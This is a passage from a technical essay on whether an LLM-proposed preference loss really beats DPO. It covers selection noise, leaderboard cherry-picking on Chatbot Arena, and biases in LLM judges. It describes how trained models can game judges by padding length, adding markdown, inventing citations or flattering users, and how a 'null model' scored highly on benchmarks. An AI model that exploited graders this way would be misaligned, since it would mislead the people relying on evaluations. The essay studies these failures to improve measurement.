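### When each proposal depends on earlier scores

The formulas so far apply when all the losses are written before any are graded. In the 2024 search, GPT-4 wrote each loss after seeing the earlier scores, so an error in one score could affect every later proposal. For example, a sum of the logistic and hinge losses scored 7.738 in the run log. The next loss doubled the logistic part and halved the hinge part, and it scored 7.856. GPT-4 concluded that balancing the two parts helped and moved on to a more elaborate mixture. If σ is 0.09, the scores from two runs of the same loss would differ by at least 0.118, the gap between these two scores, about a third of the time.

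The harm from picking a lucky loss depends on the source of the noise. Every new loss gets a new training run, new answers and new verdicts, so luck from these doesn't carry over to the next loss, though a proposer that builds on a lucky loss wastes some attempts. The 80 questions, however, stay the same. If a loss happens to suit those questions, losses derived from it probably will too, and a long search can accumulate gains that disappear on other questions.

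*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper about machine-learning competitions, gives an extreme case. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes/no questions. The best set will score about 51.6%, which is the ordinary winner's curse. But the contestant can also keep the roughly 500 sets that scored above 50% and submit their majority vote on each question. Each of those sets did slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote combines their slight advantages into a score of about 57%. On new questions it would still get 50%. In the worst case, the inflation from such adaptive reuse grows with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas with one-shot selection it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

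Their proposed defence, also called the Ladder, limits feedback by publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set step, and otherwise repeating the previous best. The contestant in the example would learn almost nothing from the random submissions. In the 2024 run log, DPO started as the best loss at 7.888, and no later score exceeded it by 0.09. With a step of that size, GPT-4 would have received the same number fourteen times. That would have kept GPT-4 from chasing noise, but also from learning that one loss had scored 6.425.

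Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) found a less drastic way to limit feedback in *The Reusable Holdout*. An analyst works on a training set, and a program checks each result against a hidden holdout set. If the two results agree within a tolerance, the program reports only the training result. If they disagree, it reports the holdout result with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns about the holdout set mainly when a finding has failed to generalise. In one of their experiments, the labels were random, so no classifier could beat 50% accuracy on new data. An analyst who reused an ordinary holdout set to pick variables got more than 60% accuracy on that set, and their method prevented this. Lu and colleagues' loop had no hidden set, since GPT-4 received the score on all 80 questions.

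Other loops have adopted simpler precautions. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, had language models write programs for problems such as packing items into bins, and put the better programs into later prompts. To compare search methods, they averaged the scores of the 50 best programs, because the single best could be a fluke, and repeated each search with ten random seeds. Averaging makes the result less noisy but removes only part of the inflation. If all 22,400 programs in their longest searches were equally good and their scores differed only by normal noise, the single best would be expected to score about 4σ above the mean, and the top 50 would still average about 3.1σ above. To correct for the remaining inflation, Surina and colleagues tested the programs on new problems from the same distribution.

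Feedback from earlier scores also helps. In a small trial on image classification, Lu and colleagues ran their search with and without reporting the scores to GPT-4. Without the scores, the search did worse and GPT-4 could not refine its earlier ideas.

### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues studied selection by companies rather than by a program. In each Chatbot Arena battle, a visitor votes between the answers of two anonymous models, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. Companies could privately test several versions of a model, release one and not publish the others' ratings. To find out how common this was, the team sampled 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and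 none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

As a test, Cohere submitted two identical copies of one of its models. They received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly noted in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This doesn't contradict the audit, because a company that can keep the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise.

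The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage, though for identical variants their estimates differ by only a few points. The audit's formula gives a rating based on n votes between evenly matched models a standard error of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, the approximation σ√(2 ln N) gives an inflation of 17.7 points, and the exact multiple from the table above gives 14.3. Arena, as the organisation now calls itself, found about 11 points in its own simulation.

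The larger disagreement is about variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues simulated 20 of them and found that the best rating rose by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper inconsistently gives about 100 points for ten variants. Arena replied that the 50-point gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that choosing a truly better variant is not a bias, since benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

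The shrinkage factor can separate real differences between variants from noise. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the ratings must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, the noise would have a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, and the shrinkage factor would be about 0.94. Roughly 47 of the 50 points would then reflect real differences in how much voters like the models. The organisers therefore seem to be right that most of the simulated gain is not statistical inflation, but it is still an unfair advantage if only some companies know that they can test many variants. The software developer Simon Willison also objected that the organisers' first reply skipped the question of cherry-picking. He argued that hiding the discarded variants' scores encourages companies to game the site and deprives the public of useful information.

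The inflation also shrinks over time as new votes arrive on the site. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes after its release. If the old votes stay in the rating, 2,000 new votes on top of 3,000 old ones would remove two-fifths of the inflation. Removing all of it would require a rating based only on the new votes.

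Even new votes don't remove every advantage from testing, because visitors sometimes repeat questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. They also fine-tuned a model on data that was 70% from Arena, which raised its win rate on a benchmark of Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that the benchmark is a static set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, and so doesn't represent the votes of real visitors.

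The 2024 loss search has no equivalent of new votes, so nothing has diluted the score that got DBAQL picked.

### Why test-set reuse often does little harm

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers had overfit to public test sets that thousands of researchers had reused for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models kept nearly the same order, and the newer models, which had the most opportunity to benefit from reuse, lost less accuracy than the older ones. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the test sets had been reused.

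In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion from more than a hundred competitions on the site Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the competition, and a hidden second part decides the final ranking. The two sets of scores were usually close, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

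These findings are compatible with a large winner's curse in a loss search because the ratio of τ to σ is much higher on ImageNet. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images with fixed labels. For a model with 75% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of images is about 0.2 percentage points, so even the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain only about 0.6 points by luck. The models that Recht and colleagues compared spanned more than 20 points. With true differences that large, the shrinkage factor is close to 1, and luck hardly affects the models' order. On MT-Bench, the noise is probably at least as large as the differences between the leading losses.

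Related models also make many of the same mistakes, so picking the best of them inflates its score less than picking the best of as many independent models. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen examined, a company that tries 27 related variants must meet the same statistical threshold as one that tries 5 to 19 independent ones. Their guarantee assumes a fixed set of variants, so it does not cover candidates generated in response to benchmark scores, such as those GPT-4 generated.

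A test set large enough to rank strong and weak models correctly can still be too small to show which of two models with similar scores is better. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on six benchmarks with 28,659 questions in total. In 391 pairs, the difference was not statistically significant even before correcting for selection. One of the other three differences also stops being significant if the model's developer privately tried three or more variants. The comparison between DBAQL and DPO has the same problem of similar scores, and would have it even if Lu and colleagues had tried no other loss.

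## What raises a judge's score without making the answer better?

Training DBAQL ten more times and averaging the grades would remove most of the luck from its score but none of the judge's bias. The biases that matter for a loss search are the ones a model can learn to exploit in training, by writing longer answers, adding headings and bold type, sounding more certain or more flattering, or writing more like the judge. Position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular place, can't affect MT-Bench grades because the judge sees one answer at a time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) also report in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that the language-model judges of 2026 hardly change their verdicts when two answers swap places.

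Researchers mostly measure the other biases by having a judge choose between two answers, because this lets them change one feature while keeping the content the same. A judge that grades single answers may react more or less strongly to that feature, so these tests are better evidence of a bias's direction than of its size on MT-Bench.

### Length

The simplest test of length bias is to ask a model for longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. Detailed answers may be better, though, so this test can't separate bias from quality.

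*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses two sets of answer pairs to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts, so a fair judge would declare a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges, from 2024 and 2025, preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of the truncated pairs, but they disagreed about the padded answers. The bias score in this table is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature minus the share for the answer without it, so zero means no preference.

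| Judge | Longer, no new facts | Markdown instead of plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

With 50 pairs, a score has a standard error of up to 0.14, so Claude and GPT-4o may have no length bias, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama clearly have one.

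Some newer judges do better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 500 comparisons on school maths problems, designed to trigger length bias. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 94% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 95%, but the smaller Gemma 4 26B was right only 76% of the time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that length bias has nearly vanished. For 21 judges, including models from the spring of 2026, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was at most about 0.01. They warn against generalising, since they used a single judging prompt. The correlation is also surprisingly low, because length alone predicts human choices on MT-Bench with a score of 0.62, where about 0.5 is chance (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026, *Opening LLM Judges*). A judge that agreed with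 people should therefore show a clear correlation with length even if it had no bias. The near-zero result may be due more to how Norman and colleagues calculated it than to the judges.

### Formatting

The last column of the table compares pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (the notation chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type) and one in plain prose. Soumik reversed the order of the answers, so position doesn't explain the result. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. To check whether people do too, two annotators judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges and 53% for GPT-4o. Two annotators give only a rough estimate of human taste, but the largest gap is 40 percentage points. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias without removing it, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini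 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

Formatting rarely makes a judge prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Yin and colleagues added typeset equations and step headings to wrong answers to maths problems and left the right answers in plain text. Their three judges, from 2025 and 2026, still chose the right answer in 91% to 98% of cases. The two results are compatible if formatting mostly decides between answers of similar quality. Answers in a loss search are usually that close, and a formatting habit that adds one point to one answer in eleven would match DBAQL's lead over DPO.

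Of Soumik's judges, GPT-4o is the closest to the GPT-4 that graded the 2024 search, and it showed almost no bias on length or markdown. The same may be true of the older GPT-4, but related models can differ, as GPT-4 Turbo's response to verbosity in the AlpacaEval test shows.

### Confidence, citations and flattery

Yin and colleagues tested for confidence bias on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. A language model rewrote the wrong answers to sound assertive and the right answers to sound hedged. Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99% of the time, and the other two judges about 92%. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had found that older judges tended to prefer neutral wording to emphatic wording, although some preferred emphatic to hedged. More capable judges were less affected. Sounding certain therefore seems to do little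 to raise a model's score with a strong judge.

Invented evidence misleads judges much more. When the wrong answers carried fake citations, accuracy fell to 79% for Opus 4.6, to 71% for gpt-oss-120b and from 93% to 51% for Gemma 4. Those questions also came from TruthfulQA, so Gemma's drop is unlikely to come from not knowing the facts. Adding a warning about this bias to the judging prompt raised Opus 4.6's accuracy to 91%. A trained model could learn to invent citations if the chosen answers in its preference pairs cite sources more often than the rejected ones.

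Emotional tone matters most for a new kind of cheap judge, the typed decision model. Most of these are language models that developers have converted to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The ordinary language-model judges of 2026 were less biased overall but cost 37 times as much, which is an obvious reason to use typed models in a loop that needs thousands of grades.

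How much a judge rewards flattery depends heavily on the values in its grading instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an automated search for 20 well-meaning values that lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers, which agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Although the prompt for writing the grading instructions did not mention sycophancy, the instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Because the search picked values for this effect, the result doesn't show how often ordinary grading instructions reward flattery.

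### Resemblance to the judge's own writing

A judge may also favour text that reads like its own. In a small test in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each compared the same models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large had a win rate of 45.5% when it judged itself, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged it and 28.2% when Claude did.

Part of that gap is leniency. Mistral Large's verdicts gave the three other challengers win rates an average of 6.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts did, and gave Mistral Large itself a win rate 12.8 points higher, which leaves about six points for self-preference. But all three judges ranked the models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral Large rated GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

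The evidence on self-preference in newer judges is mixed. Soumik found that judges did not consistently favour their own family when they compared answers by Gemini and Claude. Answers from different models also differ in quality, so a judge that chooses its own family's answer may be choosing the better one. Soumik also cites Yang and colleagues (2026), who found that self-preference is not strongly correlated with a judge's capability. In a loss search, all the answers come from versions of one small model, so self-preference would matter only if a loss moved that model's writing closer to the judge's.

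### How length control works

Length is the only one of these biases that AlpacaEval corrects for. For a given instruction, its logistic regression predicts

P(the model's answer wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ)

The first term, θ, is the judge's general preference for the model over the baseline. The second term is the effect of length, where d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the effect for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so beyond about two standard deviations extra length adds almost nothing. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline model, and ψ is how much the model's chances depend on that difficulty.

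The fit has two stages. The first estimates the difficulties γ from the verdicts on all the models on the leaderboard (more than 120 in 2024). The second keeps γ fixed and estimates θ, φ and ψ for each model from the verdicts on that model alone, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others.

AlpacaEval gets the win rate at equal length by setting d to zero, which removes the length term, and averaging the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. For example, if θ = −0.5, φ = 1 and the last term is zero, the regression predicts a 56% chance of winning when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 38% when the two are the same length.

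A developer could raise a model's length-controlled win rate by cutting all but its best answers to a few characters, so that the short answers lose and the regression attributes the losses to their length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ guards against this, but the length-controlled rate was still 12.2% with the penalty, more than three times the raw rate.

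Without the length correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. With it, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. On the leaderboard, preference-trained open models lost the most places, as one would expect if they had learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers.

### What length control leaves in

Some of the length effect remains after length control. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% with the concise prompt and 33.8% with the verbose one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a Llama model to follow length instructions, and its length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed. That six-point range is more than three times DiscoPOP's 1.84-point lead over DPO on a length-controlled win rate, although the models and baselines differ.

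The length correction removes only the part of formatting and tone's effect that varies with length, so almost all of the effect stays in the score. The regression has no term for either, so the effect of a consistent habit, such as putting headings in every answer, ends up in θ and counts as quality. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* suggests adding terms for other biases, which would be easy for features a program can count, such as lists, and harder for flattery.

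The correction also assumes that equal length is the right comparison, even though some questions deserve longer answers. It doesn't exist for MT-Bench.

### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested how much a judge's score depends on correctness. They used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. They applied one kind of change at a time to all the answers from their best-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible, with an instruction to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

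Judges also rated several qualities separately. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style rating, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. This is weaker evidence than the results from altered answers, because the same judge gives all the ratings and its overall impression of an answer may affect its style rating.

In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues used DPO to further train three models that had learned from example answers. They tested the models with a judge and, without one, on a combination of 19 benchmarks with known right answers.

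| Examples used before DPO | Arena-Hard score before and after DPO | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

After DPO, the judged Arena-Hard score rose for all three models and more than doubled for two of them, while world knowledge fell for all three. The changes in instruction following were smaller than their margins of error, and safety clearly improved only for the Magpie model. Someone who saw only the Arena-Hard scores would conclude that DPO had greatly improved all three models.

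A more extreme demonstration from 2024 used a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. With text written to mislead the judge, it got high scores on several automatic benchmarks. A preference loss is unlikely to produce such text by accident, but the result shows that an answer can score highly without depending on the question.

Judges also do badly on pairs built so that the worse answer looks better, as in the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 open-weight judges on these pairs, and on average the judges agreed with the human label 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the benchmark's easy pairs, the median judge agreed 89% of the time. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6% on the adversarial pairs, and 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length,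 formatting and other surface features. The activations therefore contained information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect. Larger commercial judges did better in Soumik's tests on 200 LLMBar pairs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.5% and GPT-4o at 73.4%.

### How far judges agree with people

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with expert labels on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers. Where the expert had picked a winner, the judges picked the same one 79% to 85% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.38 to 0.51. It is calculated as

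κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement by chance explains only part of the gap. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it and put it at about one third, but 85% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.78, not 0.48. The rest presumably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and kappa seems to include. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.48 means that judge and expert gave the same label to about 65% of all pairs. Soumik, who counted ties, found 58% to 66% agreement on a sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs before any debiasing. Judges therefore agree with people much less often when the comparisons include pairs that people consider equal.

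Human raters agree with each other on 64.6% of MT-Bench comparisons, according to Mukherjee and Sitaram, so the benchmark's human labels can't show whether a judge is better than a typical rater. The labels also reveal little of the progress in judges. Kappa on MT-Bench was 0.451 for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 0.457 for GPT-5.4, from 2026. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, it rose from 0.309 to 0.606.

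The best argument for judges is that they rank models much as human voters do. Length-controlled AlpacaEval has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena across 38 models. That is strong evidence that a judge can tell a weak chatbot from a strong one, but the models on such leaderboards differ greatly. In March 2024, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval ranged from about 2% to 50%.

If a score is again true quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations S and e across the models, the correlation between score and quality is S/√(S² + e²). A correlation of 0.98 means e is about a fifth of S. The table keeps e fixed and reduces S, so that the models are closer in quality.

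| Spread of true quality, compared with the whole leaderboard | Correlation between score and quality |
|---|---|
| the same | 0.98 |
| one half | 0.93 |
| one fifth | 0.70 |
| one tenth | 0.44 |
| one twentieth | 0.24 |

The scores of the seven published losses from the 2024 search are within 0.078 points of each other on a ten-point scale, so these losses belong near the bottom of such a table. The correlation also falls in practice. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena among eight top-performing models, although Arena-Hard is a different benchmark from AlpacaEval.

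The calculation may be too pessimistic for a loss search. Models trained from the same starting point on the same data write in mostly the same way. If their answers are similar in length and formatting, the judge overrates them all by the same amount, and the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The bias no longer cancels if a loss changes length, formatting or another shared trait that affects the judge's score.

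Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, describe a related problem in collecting training data. A judge's errors can cancel out over the comparisons that researchers used to check it against people, but not over a different selection of comparisons. For example, a judge that overrates long answers to cooking questions and underrates long answers to maths questions could look unbiased on a mixture of the two. A loss that lengthened only the cooking answers would still get a higher score because of the bias.

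## Can a loss function exploit a judge it never sees?

In the 2024 search, neither GPT-4, which proposed the losses, nor the losses themselves had access to the MT-Bench questions, the trained model's answers or the judge's instructions. A loss can still benefit from a judge's bias if the models it trains write in a way that the judge overrates. The bias cancels out when all the candidate models write alike, so exploiting it requires a loss that changes how a model writes and a search that keeps such losses.

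### What a preference loss leaves open

A preference loss depends only on the probabilities of the two stored answers in each pair, while the judge grades answers that the trained model writes. In the earlier example, the chosen answer gained 10 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 10, which gave ρ = 20. If the chosen answer had instead fallen from −120 to −130 and the rejected one from −115 to −145, ρ would still be 20 and the DPO loss would still be 0.31, but the model would be less likely to write either answer. The lost probability would have to go to other texts, and the loss does not determine which.

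Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaPO* that training usually lowers the rejected answer's probability quickly and the chosen answer's along with it, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Displacement does little harm if the texts that gain probability are about as good as the chosen answer, but it can do a lot if they are poor. They also found that the shape of the reward function affects the strength of the displacement, so two losses can lead a model to different texts from the same preference pairs.

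*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two contradictory pairs, one with A preferred to B and one with B preferred to A. Any model that treats A and B equally then minimizes the DPO loss. This includes a model that writes each of them half the time and a model that always writes C, which no rater has compared with anything. Real data seldom contain such exact contradictions, but they cover only a tiny share of the possible answers. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to answers outside the data.

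A loss can also affect length because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, a 100-token answer gains 5 and a 200-token answer gains 10, so the same change per token moves ρ further when the chosen answer is long. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length. Its modified loss produced answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance, especially in reasoning. Other losses, such as SimPO, divide each log-probability by the length of the answer. GPT-4 could not write such a correction because Lu and colleagues gave its functions the answers' total log-probabilities but not their token counts.

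The totals do give some indication of length, since longer answers are usually less probable. One of the seven published losses, PFL, compares them. At the start of training, it gives eight times the weight to pairs whose chosen answer is less probable than the rejected one. PFL's AlpacaEval results, discussed below, suggest that it trains models to be less long-winded than usual, even though most of these pairs presumably have a longer chosen answer.

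### Length growth with a reward model

Researchers first studied length growth in the older two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then uses it for reinforcement learning. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models this way on three datasets. WebGPT contains human-labelled long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical questions with labels from upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

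To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

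| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, probably because answers there were already near the length limit. The last two rows matter most for a loss search, because they show that the judges preferred models that had learned only to approach a certain length about as strongly as they preferred models trained on human preferences.

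The judges' preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain the results, however. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT, although those answers were longer (141 tokens) than those from length-only training (118). Length-only training also did worse on WebGPT and RLCD without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

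They also tried to balance the training data so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred, but this did not always remove the reward model's preference for length. On WebGPT and Stack it removed the correlation between reward and length, but the WebGPT reward model then identified the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

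### Length growth without one

A loss search of the 2024 kind has no separate reward model for a language model to learn to exploit during training. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that length grows anyway. They used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on assistant conversations and, separately, on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries), but the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

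Answers grew longest at the smallest β that Park and colleagues tested, 0.05, because a small β lets the model move further from the reference model. Lu and colleagues used the same value throughout their search. The models and data differ, so answers in the search didn't necessarily double in length, but β gave little protection against such growth.

In DPO, β times an answer's log-ratio serves as an implicit reward. Park and colleagues plotted this reward against answer length. They found little or no relationship for answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward for answers that the trained model wrote, which are the only kind a judge grades.

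Their remedy adds α times the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers to βρ before applying the logistic loss, so pairs count for less when the chosen answer is longer and for more when it is shorter. In one comparison, they trained models on the conversations with and without this term for two passes over the data, and GPT-4 judged the answers during training. Without the term, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of the first pass, and the win rate peaked at that point. With it, the win rate rose steadily and finished higher, and the answers were little more than half as long.

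Park and colleagues suggest that DPO's early success came from exploiting the judge's bias. If so, the loss exploited a judge that had no part in training. The early peak fits this explanation, but it could also come from ordinary overfitting. Their other results are less clear-cut. When they changed only the length term and kept β the same, win rates did not differ significantly on either dataset.

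### Drift can help a score only up to a point

The further a loss moves a model from its reference model, the more room it has to change the model's writing. Rafailov and colleagues measured how a judge's verdict changes as a model moves away from its reference model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared their summaries with the ones in the dataset.

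Win rates rose as the models moved away from the reference, peaked and then fell. With smaller values of β, which allow more drift, models often did best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This last result is consistent with IPO's squared loss, which pulls a pair back once ρ has grown too large.

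The curve fits a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had introduced for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the trained model and the reference model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its derivative is zero. In the original study, R was the score from a fixed "gold-standard" reward model that stood in for human raters, while the language model optimised a second reward model trained on the gold model's labels. Rafailov and colleagues instead used the win rate as judged by GPT-4 for R.

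The formula implies that a loss that trains a model too far gets a lower score from the judge, so drift cannot raise the score indefinitely. But if β is fixed at a value that leaves DPO short of the peak, a loss with slightly more drift will look better, and if DPO is past the peak, a loss with slightly less drift will. GPT-4 could change the effective β inside the function, and it did so in DBAQL, which divides βρ by 0.9 in its logistic part and multiplies it by 0.9 in its exponential part. It is unknown whether this moved the model towards the peak, since a single run can't show it.

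The study also tested whether controlling length would remove the problem. The length term from Park and colleagues changed the trade-off between drift and win rate, but the win rate still peaked and then fell, so models must be exploiting something besides length. Weaker models still relied most on length, which explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter models than in the larger ones.

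For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate also had almost no relationship to its training loss or to how well it ordered the preference pairs. A researcher therefore can't tell from the loss that a model has passed its best point.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, found the same pattern with a newer kind of loss, which divides log-probabilities by length and stops training on a pair once the chosen answer is ahead by a set margin. As they raised the margin from 0 to 1, scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rose and then fell.

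### How selection can favour the judge's taste

A judge's preferences can enter the training data before any search begins. Many developers now have a language model or a reward model choose the preferred answers, and training on these choices passes on that model's preferences, whatever the loss. In Wu and colleagues' second Llama 3 set-up, a reward model ranked newly generated answers, and DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.2% to 48.2%. That rise is larger than RePO's 6.5-point lead over DPO in the original set-up. The new answers may simply be better training material, and win rates can't show whether the rise came from that or from preferences that the reward model and the judge share.

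Preferences in the training data can't by themselves determine which loss wins a search, because every candidate trains on the same pairs. They matter if some losses move the model further toward those preferences than others do, and if the search rewards this. Hand-designed losses go through a similar selection. Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers tune SimPO's learning rate, β and margin to improve its win rate on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval. Tuning against a judge may therefore have helped the baselines in a comparison too.

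Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, reports answer lengths as well as win rates, which makes the effect of selection visible. Sun's method, DPOP, adds a penalty on the answer that the reference model would write. On Llama 3, DPOP beat SimPO by 9.9 points on raw win rate but by only 2.3 points on length-controlled win rate, and its answers were 17% longer. Sun acknowledges that the raw gain may partly reflect length and uses the length-controlled rate as the main measure.

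The choice of measure also affects which settings win. These are the five best settings of DPOP on Gemma 2, in order of answer length:

| Average answer length | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,970 | 73.76 | 78.22 |
| 1,981 | 72.88 | 77.22 |
| 1,999 | 74.13 | 77.47 |
| 2,014 | 74.01 | 77.22 |
| 2,073 | 74.69 | 76.84 |

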